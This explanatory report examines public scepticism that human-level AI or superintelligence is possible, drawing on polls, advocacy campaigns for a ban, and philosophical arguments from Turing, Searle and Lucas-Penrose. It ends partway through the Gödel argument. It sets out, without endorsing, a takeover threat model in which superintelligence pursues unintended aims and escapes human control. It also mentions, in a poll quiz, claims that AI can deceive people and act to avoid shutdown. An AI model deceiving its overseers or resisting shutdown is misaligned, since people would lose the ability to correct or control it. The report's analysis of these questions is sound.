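# Public doubt that advanced AI is possible, and whether stressing a shared worry helps advocates

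## Five different doubts about advanced AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things for which people need intelligence, such as holding a conversation, writing a program or proving a theorem. Since the field began, researchers have argued about whether such software could one day match the human mind in every area, and what would happen if it then surpassed it. In the 2020s the argument moved into politics. Campaign groups, scientists and some legislators now warn that machines far more intelligent than people could kill everyone or take control permanently, and they want governments to stop companies from building them. Many of the people they address do not believe that such machines will ever exist. Others expect them to exist but are not alarmed, or have more pressing worries. The word "scepticism" is used for all of these reactions, although they have little in common.

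### Human-level AI and superintelligence

From here on, human-level AI means AI that does nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

Most writers call the first of these "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, but they define it quite differently. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and look for it with tests adapted from those that psychologists give to people. They leave out specialised professional knowledge, so a machine could pass and still be bad at tax law. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked AI experts about a much stronger form of AI, one that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.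 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the usual definitions, arguing that human cognition is not general either, and proposes measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Two people who disagree about whether AGI is possible may therefore be thinking of different machines.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom helped establish the standard definition of superintelligence. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay, described an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains" in every cognitive domain that matters. Bostrom did not claim to know whether human-level AI would take decades or centuries, but he expected the step from there to superintelligence to go much faster, possibly because a machine able to design a better machine could then repeat the process. Because of this reasoning, advocates of a ban often move almost immediately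 from human-level AI to superintelligence. A listener who accepts that human-level AI is possible may well doubt that superintelligence would follow.

Legislators have defined superintelligence differently. Sanders and Casar announced a United States bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. Their summary of it counts any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which includes human-level AI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes a British proposal that defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own and escape human oversight, with no comparison to humans. Someone certain that no machine will ever outthink a person could still accept that AI meeting the British definition is possible.

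### Who the advocates are and what they ask for

"Advocates" here means people and groups who campaign for limits on AI because they think it could cause human extinction or permanent loss of control. They agree more about the danger than about what to do about it.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, gathered the broadest coalition so far with its Statement on Superintelligence, reported in Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (22 October 2025). The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. According to *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the right-wing broadcaster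 Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

Sanders and Casar go further, calling for a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place. Miotti makes a narrower proposal on behalf of ControlAI, a non-profit, in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. He writes that governments should prohibit superintelligence worldwide and let other AI development continue. He also rejects the proposal of several AI company heads to slow the pace, arguing that this would still lead to superintelligence. ControlAI drafted a bill along these lines, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in the British parliament in September 2026, although Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that bills of this type very rarely become law.

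Street protesters tend to make simpler demands. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* describes a march of hundreds of people led by the group Pause AI UK. In November 2026 another group, Stop The AI Race, held rallies in about twenty cities to call for a treaty between the United States and China banning superintelligence. The San Francisco rally drew around 150 people, according to La Nación's *Manifestantes piden a Trump y Xi un tratado para frenar la carrera*.

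### The argument in four premises

Advocates tell the story in many ways, but the core of it needs only four claims:

1. People can build superintelligence.
2. Someone will build it.
3. It may pursue aims that its makers did not intend.
4. If it does, humans could not stop it.

If all four premises hold, building superintelligence may end in human extinction or permanent loss of control over the future. Some advocates hold a stronger version. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that campaigns for an international agreement, expects extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present understanding. This view changes "may" in the third premise to "almost certainly will".

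Bostrom supported the first premise by pointing to the brain, a physical system that produces general intelligence and that engineers could in principle copy piece by piece if nothing else worked. Machines would then be able to process information faster than brains and make copies of themselves that already know everything the original had learned. MIRI's essay *The Problem* also claims that there is no reason for the human level to be the upper limit of intelligence.

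The second premise rests mostly on what companies declare. According to the preamble to the Statement on Superintelligence, which thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, many leading AI companies have the stated goal of building superintelligence in the coming decade. A declared goal is stronger evidence that companies are putting in effort and money than that they will succeed, and some of the doubts below start from that difference.

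*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a June 2026 essay in Persuasion, argues for the third premise by contrasting superintelligence with nuclear weapons. It says that a bomb is a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it, whereas a superintelligent system would be an agent with its own objectives, and that no technical method for controlling such an agent is in sight. The best-known illustration of the fourth premise comes from Bostrom's later book, also called *Superintelligence*. The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because humans are more intelligent, and the fate of humans could come to depend on machines in the same way. The analogy shows what a wide enough gap in intelligence can do, but not how wide the gap would have to be, or whether a species that builds its own rival can keep control of it.

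None of the four premises specifies a weapon or a date. An extinction scenario is a step-by-step story that adds such details, and it has its own weak points.

### The five doubts

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy catalogued objections to concerns about AI risk in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), including "Superintelligence is Impossible", "Too Far" and "Something Else is More Important". Most of the objections are versions of five positions.

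**Such AI is impossible.** On this view, no machine could ever reach human-level intelligence, even in principle. A doubter might say, "A computer follows rules, and no pile of rules will ever add up to a mind." This denies the first premise, so the other three no longer apply. Philosophers have defended this view in several ways. A milder version accepts that machines could match human intelligence but denies that they could far surpass it.

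**Present methods will not produce it.** "A chatbot guesses the next word, and a bigger chatbot just guesses better." This doubt disputes the second premise, at least as advocates usually put it, but not the first. It holds that the companies are trying to build superintelligence, but with methods that will not produce it. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a longer survey of objections, cites the writer Erik Larson for a version of this doubt. He argues that researchers have neglected the hard work that general intelligence would need in favour of practical applications, so there is no clear path to it at present.

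**It is far off.** Someone with this doubt might say, "My great-grandchildren can worry about that." A well-known sceptical comparison is that worrying about superintelligence is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. People who think advanced AI is far off often also doubt present methods, but a person can hold either doubt without the other. They might think present methods are hopeless but expect a better idea within five years, or think the methods are sound but need another century of work.

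The second premise gives no date, so someone can accept it and still think advanced AI is far off. That view does contradict the claim that someone will build it soon, which advocates need to explain why governments should act this year. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that making such machines safe may take even longer than building them. If so, even a distant danger can call for early work. Their survey is a poor basis for judging sceptics' arguments, though a good place to find them, because they sort the objections by the type of mistake they think each involves.

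**It would come, but stay harmless or under control.** People who say "If it misbehaves, we pull the plug" may still expect superintelligence next year. The position covers two beliefs, and Field's questionnaire gave each its own statement. One is that future AIs will be tools "without their own goals or drives", which denies the third premise. The other is that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off, which accepts that it might misbehave but denies the fourth. The two beliefs need separate replies, because explaining how a machine might acquire unwanted aims will not worry someone who is relying on the off switch.

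**It is dangerous, but other problems come first.** People with this doubt might say, "You may be right, but people are losing their jobs now." They accept all four premises but reject a further, unstated step from "this could end humanity" to "so this deserves our attention ahead of other things". More evidence for the premises is therefore unlikely to move them very far. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that the choice is a false one and that work on safe machines would also help with many of the rival problems. Whether it would help depends on the problem and the kind of work.

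### Doubting superintelligence while fearing AI

One of the five doubts implies another, since anyone who thinks human-level AI is impossible must also think that present methods will fail to produce it. Otherwise, people can combine the doubts quite freely. An engineer can think today's systems will never lead to human-level AI and still be terrified of whatever replaces them, while a colleague expects superintelligence within three years and looks forward to it.

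None of the doubts rules out being afraid of AI, and this matters more for persuasion. Take a retired bookkeeper who is certain that no machine will ever think. She gets a call in her grandson's voice, asking for bail money, and learns the next day that a fraudster cloned the voice with cheap software. Her niece, a translator, has lost most of her clients to a program. She has also read that AI might help a terrorist design a virus. She can fear all of this without changing her view about minds, because none of these fears depends on any of the four premises. The fraud works because the voice fools her, and the niece's clients left because the program was cheap and good enough. To help with the virus, a program would only have to supply biology that the terrorist doesn't know.

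Real protests show similar divisions. Common Dreams' *'Don't Wait, Regulate'* reports that in September 2026 a Polish group placed about thirty robots outside the Digital Affairs Ministry in Warsaw to chant for regulation. The robots' slogans and the group's questions to the government were about jobs and retraining. At the London march, one protester called the dangers to cyber security "massive" and important, but separate from the extra risk that had brought him out. Politicians tend to combine the two kinds of worry. When the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American bill in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it mentioned machines that humans cannot control, as well as AI systems hacking into companies and the possible use of AI to make bioweapons.

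A person can consistently hold one of these doubts without another, but Field found that his experts' answers clustered. Those who saw future AI as a tool without goals also tended to think that people could switch it off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. His sample was small and consisted largely of academic machine learning researchers, so it provides little evidence about the bookkeeper. The results do suggest that specialists, at least, tend to hold several doubts together, and that a message conceding one doubt may still face another.

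An advocate would probably lose an argument with the bookkeeper about whether machines can think, but could still send her a **shared-worry message**. Such a message admits a disagreement, for example about superintelligence, and appeals to a concern that speaker and listener both hold. The advocate might say, "You think no machine will ever be smarter than we are, and I think one might. But neither of us wants companies selling software that can clone your grandson's voice or help somebody make a virus, and at the moment hardly anyone checks whether it can."

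This kind of message admits the disagreement by definition, unlike the long lists of concerns that coalitions often publish. Hardin's announcement for the Future of Life Institute lists concerns ranging from economic displacement and loss of civil liberties to extinction. The declaration that The News International describes in *2026 Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) calls for a halt to the race for superintelligence, along with protection of children and legal liability for companies. Both come close to this kind of message because they offer something to people with different fears. But such lists don't acknowledge the disagreement, and a reader who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy will still find it among the demands.

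The message helps the advocate only if the shared worry also supports a measure that the advocate wants. It clearly can support the agency that Sanders and Casar propose, which would monitor advanced systems for dangerous capabilities, including unauthorised cyberattacks. The bookkeeper has enough reason to want that. It would be harder to persuade her to support a ban on superintelligence alone, which Miotti asks for, because it would do nothing about the man with her grandson's voice. She might sign anyway, since the ban forbids only something that she thinks nobody can build.

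## How many people hold each doubt, and the reasons they give

Few people flatly deny that advanced AI is possible, at least in the United States, where most of the polls below took place. Many more doubt that it will come soon, that it would kill everyone, or that it deserves attention ahead of other problems. The exact size of each group is hard to measure because pollsters usually ask about one doubt at a time, each in different words, and a change of wording can double the number of people who appear worried.

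### Whether and when it will arrive

The most direct evidence on whether people think advanced AI is possible comes from Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents saw descriptions of two kinds of AI before being asked what they expected. "Expert-level AI" meant autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, or roughly human-level AI. "Superhuman AI" meant systems that significantly exceed the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks, or superintelligence. Of the respondents, 75% expected somebody to develop expert-level AI, 15% expected something to prevent it, and 10% were unsure. For superhuman AI, the figures were 67%, 23% and 11%.

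At most 23% of them think superintelligence impossible, and the true share is probably lower. Bryson Gillette's figure combines people who thought the technology would fall short with people who thought governments would step in, and the second group presumably believes superhuman AI is possible. When the firm asked for a date instead, very few respondents chose "never" for either kind of AI. For human-level AI, the share who doubt it is possible in principle must therefore be below 15%, and perhaps far below. Another 30% figure from the survey is the share who said that superhuman AI *should* never be developed, which doesn't measure how many think it never will be.

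The survey may understate doubt. Its descriptions told respondents that Google, OpenAI and other companies were already working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought the step from there to superhuman AI might take only months or weeks. This could easily influence someone who had never considered the matter. The forecasting question was also mainly about *how* companies would develop such AI, with minimal safeguards or with better ones, so respondents without strong views could choose from several answers that said it would be developed. The survey's client also campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Still, respondents did not accept everything they had read. Few thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so there is more doubt about the rapid step that Bostrom expected than about either kind of AI.

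Belief was somewhat lower in an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll. According to Android Central, 64% of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would become able to do every intellectual task that people can. The other 36% include people who were unsure or thought it merely unlikely, so they did not all think it impossible.

In 2018, well before chatbots were widely used, Zhang and Dafoe asked 2,000 American adults how likely it was that, by 2028, machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median answer, reported in *Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), was 54%. The 2018 and 2025 results cannot show whether belief has risen, because the first survey asked for a probability and the second offered "will" and "won't". They do make it unlikely that the public was convinced until recently that human-level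 AI was impossible.

People who knew less about what AI can already do were more likely to doubt that superhuman AI will arrive. Bryson Gillette quizzed its 2,000 respondents on current AI capabilities, and 31% of low scorers thought something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 24% of moderate scorers and 15% of high scorers. Only about 300 respondents were low scorers, so the margin of error for that group is about six points, but the 16-point gap between low and high scorers is too large to be due to sampling error.

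It would be natural to conclude that doubt comes from ignorance, but the quiz builds in some of that result. A respondent earned marks for knowing that AI can already deceive people and can already act to avoid being shut down. Anyone with a low opinion of AI would therefore lose marks for having it. (Too high an opinion cost marks as well, because the firm also counted it as an error to think that AI already has genuine emotions or can run a successful company.)

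When respondents rated their own knowledge, the pattern nearly reversed. Of those who claimed only a basic understanding, 17% thought that something would prevent superhuman AI, compared with 24% of those who claimed a working knowledge and 36% of those who claimed advanced or expert knowledge. Nobody checked these claims. Age may account for part of the pattern, because younger people, especially young men, were more likely to claim a good knowledge of AI, and adults under 55 were twice as likely as older ones to think something would prevent superhuman AI (28% and 14%). Careless answering could also contribute. People who click at random will do badly in a quiz, sometimes claim to be experts, and pick unpopular answers more often than careful respondents do, which would raise the figures for both low scorers and self-described experts. Another possibility is that self-described experts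 have more faith in governments, since their 36%, like the overall 23%, includes people who expect a ban. These numbers therefore don't establish that teaching people what AI can do would remove the doubt, or that insiders share it.

Doubt about timing is harder to measure. Bryson Gillette's respondents agreed much less about when such AI would arrive than about whether it would, and they expected superhuman AI much later than expert-level AI. In March 2026 a Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 51% of Americans thought AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast, and 8% more slowly. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that in October 64% told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 8% too slowly. Neither question measures when people expect advanced AI,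 since someone can think AI is moving too fast and still put superintelligence a century away. But few members of the public seem to share a complaint common among technical sceptics, that AI has failed to live up to its promises.

None of these questions separates doubt about methods from doubt about timing, so the polls cannot show how many people hold the first.

### How many expect a catastrophe

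In September 2026 current and former employees of Anthropic, an AI company, warned publicly that AI could kill everyone, and three polls followed within weeks. The research firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% said it was almost certain that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Sputnik's *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026) adds that 15% saw a small risk, 7% saw none, and the rest, about 15%, gave no answer. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so its figures need some caution, but those for the three higher levels of risk match The Express Tribune's.

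With a scale like this, the headline depends on which answers the writer groups together. The same responses could be reported as "17% of Americans think AI will almost certainly destroy humanity", "37% see a significant risk or worse", "63% see at least a moderate risk" or "78% see some risk". Only 7% said there is nothing to fear, but a person who calls the risk small might well disagree with advocates about nearly everything.

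Trump and Harris voters gave fairly similar answers in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In each group, 17% chose "almost certain". They differed mostly over "significant", which 26% of Harris voters and 17% of Trump voters chose.

Two weeks later, 73% of Americans said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so, while 2% volunteered that neither would do any harm.

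Quinnipiac made people choose between the fear that AI might act on its own and the fear that humans will misuse it, so the 33% who chose the first doesn't include people who fear both but chose misuse. CBS News and YouGov, who polled 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, asked about the two fears separately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and that even more worry about people using the models to do harm. Both polls found more concern about human misuse, but only Quinnipiac's format makes the fear of autonomous AI look like a minority concern.

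The retired bookkeeper who doubts that any machine will ever think could easily have answered either questionnaire, and she would sincerely have chosen human misuse.

Polls from other months gave much lower figures for extinction. In October 2026, 33% of respondents to an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll on possible consequences of the growth of AI saw a high risk of human extinction, including 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans (ABC News, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 2026). Earlier that year, 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled for the magazine The Argument thought extinction from AI likely (Jain, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 2026). The Yahoo/YouGov poll of October 2025 had found twice that share.

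| Poll | What respondents judged | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Very or somewhat concerned | 73% |
| Politico/Public First in The Express Tribune, September 2026 | Advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | At least a moderate risk | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov in Android Central, October 2025 | AI will destroy humanity | Somewhat or very likely | 53% |
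| ABC/Post/Ipsos in ABC News, October 2026 | Human extinction due to the growth of AI | High risk | 33% |
| The Argument in Jain, May–June 2026 | Humanity would go extinct because of AI | Likely | 27% |

The twenty-point drop between the October polls is much more likely to come from differences in their questions than from a fall in fear of extinction, since warnings grew louder over that year. Of the wordings in the table, "concerned" is the easiest to agree with. A woman who thinks there is a one-in-fifty chance that AI will end humanity can be very concerned about it, as she would be about the same chance of her plane crashing. She would also be right to tell The Argument that extinction is not likely, and she might tell Ipsos that the risk is not high. She would then appear as worried in one poll and as a sceptic in the other two, though her answers are consistent.

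The surrounding questions also matter. The ABC list put extinction next to the hacking of secure computer systems, which 73% called a high risk, and the loss of many jobs (65%). Extinction may seem remote beside harms that people see in the news. Scales also differ in how they accommodate people with no opinion. About 15% of Politico's respondents gave no answer, but only about 2% of Quinnipiac's did, so some of Quinnipiac's respondents may have said "somewhat concerned" when they would have chosen "don't know" online.

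The Yahoo/YouGov and Argument questions both asked what was likely, yet one result is nearly double the other, so wording does not explain all the differences in the table. The Argument polled registered voters and YouGov polled adults generally, but that difference seems too small to produce such a gap. People tend to agree with statements when a pollster presents several in a row, and YouGov's respondents also judged it likely that AI would help to cure cancer and stop climate change (60%). Many respondents probably have no settled view on whether humanity will survive AI and form one while reading the question.

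For the same reason, Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 baseline is hard to compare with the 17% who told Public First in 2026 that destruction was almost certain. Zhang and Dafoe found that 12% of respondents expected the outcome of high-level machine intelligence to be extremely bad, "possibly human extinction". But "extremely bad" also covers disasters that leave survivors, and the question was about the most likely outcome rather than the size of a risk.

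The firm Russian Field surveyed 1,800 Russians between 3 and 6 November 2026. According to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Большинство россиян назвали реальной угрозу потери контроля над ИИ* (2026), 59% thought that fears of AI escaping human control were definitely or probably justified, while 31% thought them exaggerated. The sceptical share was larger than in most of the American polls, although Russian Field explicitly offered "exaggerated" as an answer. Older Russians were the most likely to call the fears justified (68% of those over 60, compared with 49% of those under 30), whereas in the October AP-NORC poll, Americans under 30 were more concerned about AI than those over 60.

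People who are not worried about extinction may still want limits on AI. In Quinnipiac's published totals, 25% of respondents were unconcerned about human survival, and 91% thought it very or somewhat important that the United States establish guardrails for AI. Even if the other 9% were all among the unconcerned, 16 of every 25 unconcerned respondents would still think guardrails important. Similarly, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed them down, so at least 11 of every 25 unconcerned respondents agreed.

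### Where AI ranks among other problems

In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. 25% of all voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but left it out of their top two. They made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction.

Jain describes them in his title as people who "don't care". Another possible explanation is that the answer "likely" had no date attached, so a voter may expect AI to wipe out humanity centuries from now and worry more about a rent increase in January. Others may care but see nothing that they or a politician could do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota whom the Associated Press interviewed about its October poll, mentioned the film *Terminator* and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His main concern was driverless trucks on Interstate 35.

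In another survey, researchers at Chapman University ask Americans every year how much each of a long list of things frightens them. Fears about AI entered the top ten for the first time in spring 2026, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). AI harming the political process ranked third, after corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. AI replacing people at work and AI damaging personal relationships were both in the top 25.

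The Chapman and Argument results are compatible because the surveys used different formats. Chapman's respondents could say they feared twenty things at once, while The Argument's voters could pick only two issues, so choosing AI meant leaving out an issue like prices or health care. The fears were also about different things. Those ranked third and seventh at Chapman concern elections and the economy, not superintelligence. An advocate who cites the Chapman ranking as support for a ban on superintelligence may be citing people who were worried about fake videos of candidates.

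Chapman also found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. The correspondent who presented the results could not tell whether using AI makes people trust it more or whether enthusiasts use it more. Bryson Gillette similarly found that frequent users and self-described experts were more open to unrestricted development than other people.

### The reasons people give

The best source on people's reasons for disagreeing, which rating scales don't capture, is *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities. In 2023 the organisation showed 1,101 Americans a one-sentence statement by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents said whether they agreed and briefly explained why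 in their own words. Two researchers then sorted the comments of the 342 people who disagreed into themes, and a comment could fall under several.

| Theme | Share of the 342 dissenters | One dissenter's words |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
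| Humans will keep control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
| AI is not capable of it | 5% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| It is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

These figures are shares of the people who disagreed with the statement, who made up less than a third of the sample, so even the most common reason came from only about one in nine of all respondents. The researchers did not code the comments of people who agreed, some of whom may have had the same doubts. They also did not weight the sample to match the population. In an earlier, weighted survey by Rethink Priorities, 59% of Americans agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed.

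The theme closest to doubting that advanced AI is possible even in principle is "not capable", which covers about 17 people, though not all of them went that far. One wrote that there is "no way a computer is intelligent enough or even close to becoming sentient", which could refer only to the computers of 2023 or also to any future computer. Others argued that an AI without feelings would have no reason to take over. Two people objected that AI has no physical body.

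By contrast, "other priorities" is exactly the doubt that AI may be dangerous but other problems come first. The statement must have encouraged this doubt, since its mention of pandemics and nuclear war prompts people to compare them with AI. Many made such comparisons, and several seem to have objected to the comparison more than to the concern. One dissenter was "not the biggest fan of AI" but did not think it nearly as serious as a pandemic. Many others brought up problems that the statement does not mention, especially climate change: "The change in environment will make us extinct way way sooner". Younger dissenters gave this kind of reason much more often than older ones (43.3% versus 27.8%). The researchers found this difference while exploring the data and recommend checking it in a larger sample.

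Some people who rejected the idea that AI would cause human extinction were still quite frightened of AI. One saw much more danger in "governments around the world using the tech on their own people". Another called AI a tool that people can use for harm. Advocates who treat such people as unconcerned will misjudge them.

The "not yet" comments are the most dated. One person complained, "I can't even get Siri to reliable dictate my text messages", and another said that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", which is also a doubt about methods. Someone else remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had gone by. The researchers were struck by how many people moved directly from "AI cannot do this now" to "we need not worry now". That conclusion follows only if there will be enough time to react once AI becomes dangerous.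 Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy dispute that assumption, but the dissenters hardly ever stated it, let alone defended it.

The "control" comments include both beliefs that Field separated in his questionnaire. Some people thought that a program can only do what its programmers tell it to. One admitted to not understanding AI very well but asked why nobody could just shut the computer off. A smaller number relied on regulation, which is a reason to expect safety only if it is passed. The "benefits" comments were mixed, and some of their writers wanted AI under control "like nuclear weapons" and objected only to the gloom.

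It is unclear how much of this still holds in late 2026. The person who described a problem with Siri may have changed her mind or found a newer example. In the Politico poll, 26% of Americans thought AI leaders who warn of extinction are doing it as marketing, a reason that does not appear among the 2023 themes.

The researchers also warn that people may not know why they disagree. Someone who dislikes being told to panic may write "climate change is more urgent" because the form asks for a reason and that one sounds respectable. Others may have several objections and write down only one. In either case, an advocate could fully answer the stated reason and the person would still tick "disagree".

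## Arguments that no machine could match the human mind

Few members of the public say outright that human-level AI is impossible, but philosophers, mathematicians and engineers have argued that it is since before electronic computers existed. A sound argument for this would matter even if few people accepted it, because it would refute the advocates' first premise, that people can build superintelligence.

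Matching the human mind could mean only doing whatever a person can do, or it could mean also having an inner life, in which words mean something to the machine and success feels like something. The advocates' argument requires only the first. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) tried to avoid this ambiguity by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a test of performance. In his "imitation game", an interrogator questions a person and a computer without seeing either, and tries to work out which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. He then replied to nine objections, and most of the arguments below are versions of them.

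### "It only does what it is programmed to do"

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace described the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never finished. She wrote that it had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do whatever people knew how to order it to perform. Her remark grew into an argument:

1. A computer does only what its programmers tell it to do.
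2. Programmers can tell it to do only what they know how to do themselves.
3. Nobody knows how to write out general intelligence as a list of instructions.
4. So no computer will ever have it.

A program determines each operation a computer carries out, but its programmers may not know what the output will be. Turing wrote that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had been too hasty to work out the consequences of his own instructions. A critic could fairly attribute that surprise to Turing's haste rather than to anything original in the machine. Turing's better example was a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict the next one. But unpredictability alone doesn't show originality, since a roulette wheel is also hard to predict.

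Turing's more serious reply was that programmers need not write out the skill. They could write a program that simulates a child's mind and then teach it, and the teacher would be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside. This refutes the claim that programmers can pass on only what they know how to do. The engineers who build today's AI models write a procedure for learning, and the model learns abilities from its training data that none of them could have written down. Some of Turing's readers might have found it paradoxical that a machine could learn while the rules of its learning procedure stayed fixed, so he compared those rules to the United States Constitution, which stays much the same while the laws made under it change.

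Turing thought Lovelace had judged the evidence available to her correctly. He was less patient with people who say a machine will never be kind, fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream or do anything really new. He suspected they were generalising from the machines they had seen, each built for one narrow purpose, much as English children conclude that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. The survey respondent who could not get Siri to take dictation reasoned the same way.

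### Understanding and feeling

Another of Turing's opponents, Professor Geoffrey Jefferson, said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing replied that we could be certain a machine feels anything only by being that machine, and that the same is true of other people, whom we politely assume to have minds. He imagined an examiner asking the sonnet-writing machine whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The machine answers that it would scan, but nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. Turing thought that if a machine could consistently give such answers, Jefferson would no longer call them an easy contrivance.

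The American philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that even perfect answers would not be enough. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions. The man looks up the shapes, copies out whatever shapes the book prescribes and passes them back, and the people outside are convinced that they are dealing with a Chinese speaker. Searle's argument runs:

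1. A computer program handles symbols purely by their form.
2. Handling symbols by their form is not enough for understanding what they mean. The man in the room does it perfectly and understands nothing.
3. So running a program, whatever the program, is not enough for understanding.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* separates this conclusion from Searle's broader one, that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

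Critics have mostly attacked the second step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the "systems reply", which holds that the man is only one component and that the system as a whole might understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand English although none of its cells does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and that he would then be the whole system but still wouldn't understand Chinese. His critics say that he would then have a second mind inside him that he doesn't know about. People's intuitions differ on this, and more examples of the same sort are unlikely to settle the disagreement.

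Even if Searle's argument is correct, it does not rule out human-level AI, because his story assumes that the room answers every question as well as a Chinese speaker would. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he distinguished "strong AI", the claim that a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, from "weak AI", which only simulates one, and that he attacked the strong claim. The difference between a simulation and the real thing sometimes matters a great deal, since a simulated storm does not get anything wet. But a correct total from a simulated accountant is still correct, and a simulated biologist's instructions for making a virus would work as well as a real biologist's.

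Searle's argument also doesn't support some of the dissenters in the Rethink Priorities survey, who thought that an AI without feelings would have no reason to take over. A chess program has no wish to win, at least not in the sense that a person does, but it still captures its opponent's queen. To conclude that an AI won't act against us because it feels nothing, one would have to show that only felt desires can steer behaviour. One could also argue that some intellectual tasks are impossible without consciousness. That would limit what machines can do, but Searle's room can't be an example of it, since he set it up so that the man does everything right.

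### Gödel's theorem

A third group of arguments starts from a mathematical result that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which are fixed sets of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. For any formal system strong enough for basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system is consistent, the sentence is true and the system cannot prove it.

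The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this refutes the idea that the mind is a machine. A computer that proves theorems is in effect a formal system, so there is a truth that it can't prove but that a human who understands Gödel's theorem can see. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, later developed a more careful version. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* reproduces a summary of it that goes roughly as follows:

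1. Suppose that some formal system F captures all my powers of reasoning.
2. I know that I am sound, meaning that I never prove anything false. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F′ cannot establish that sentence. So I can do something that F′ cannot, and the supposition was wrong.

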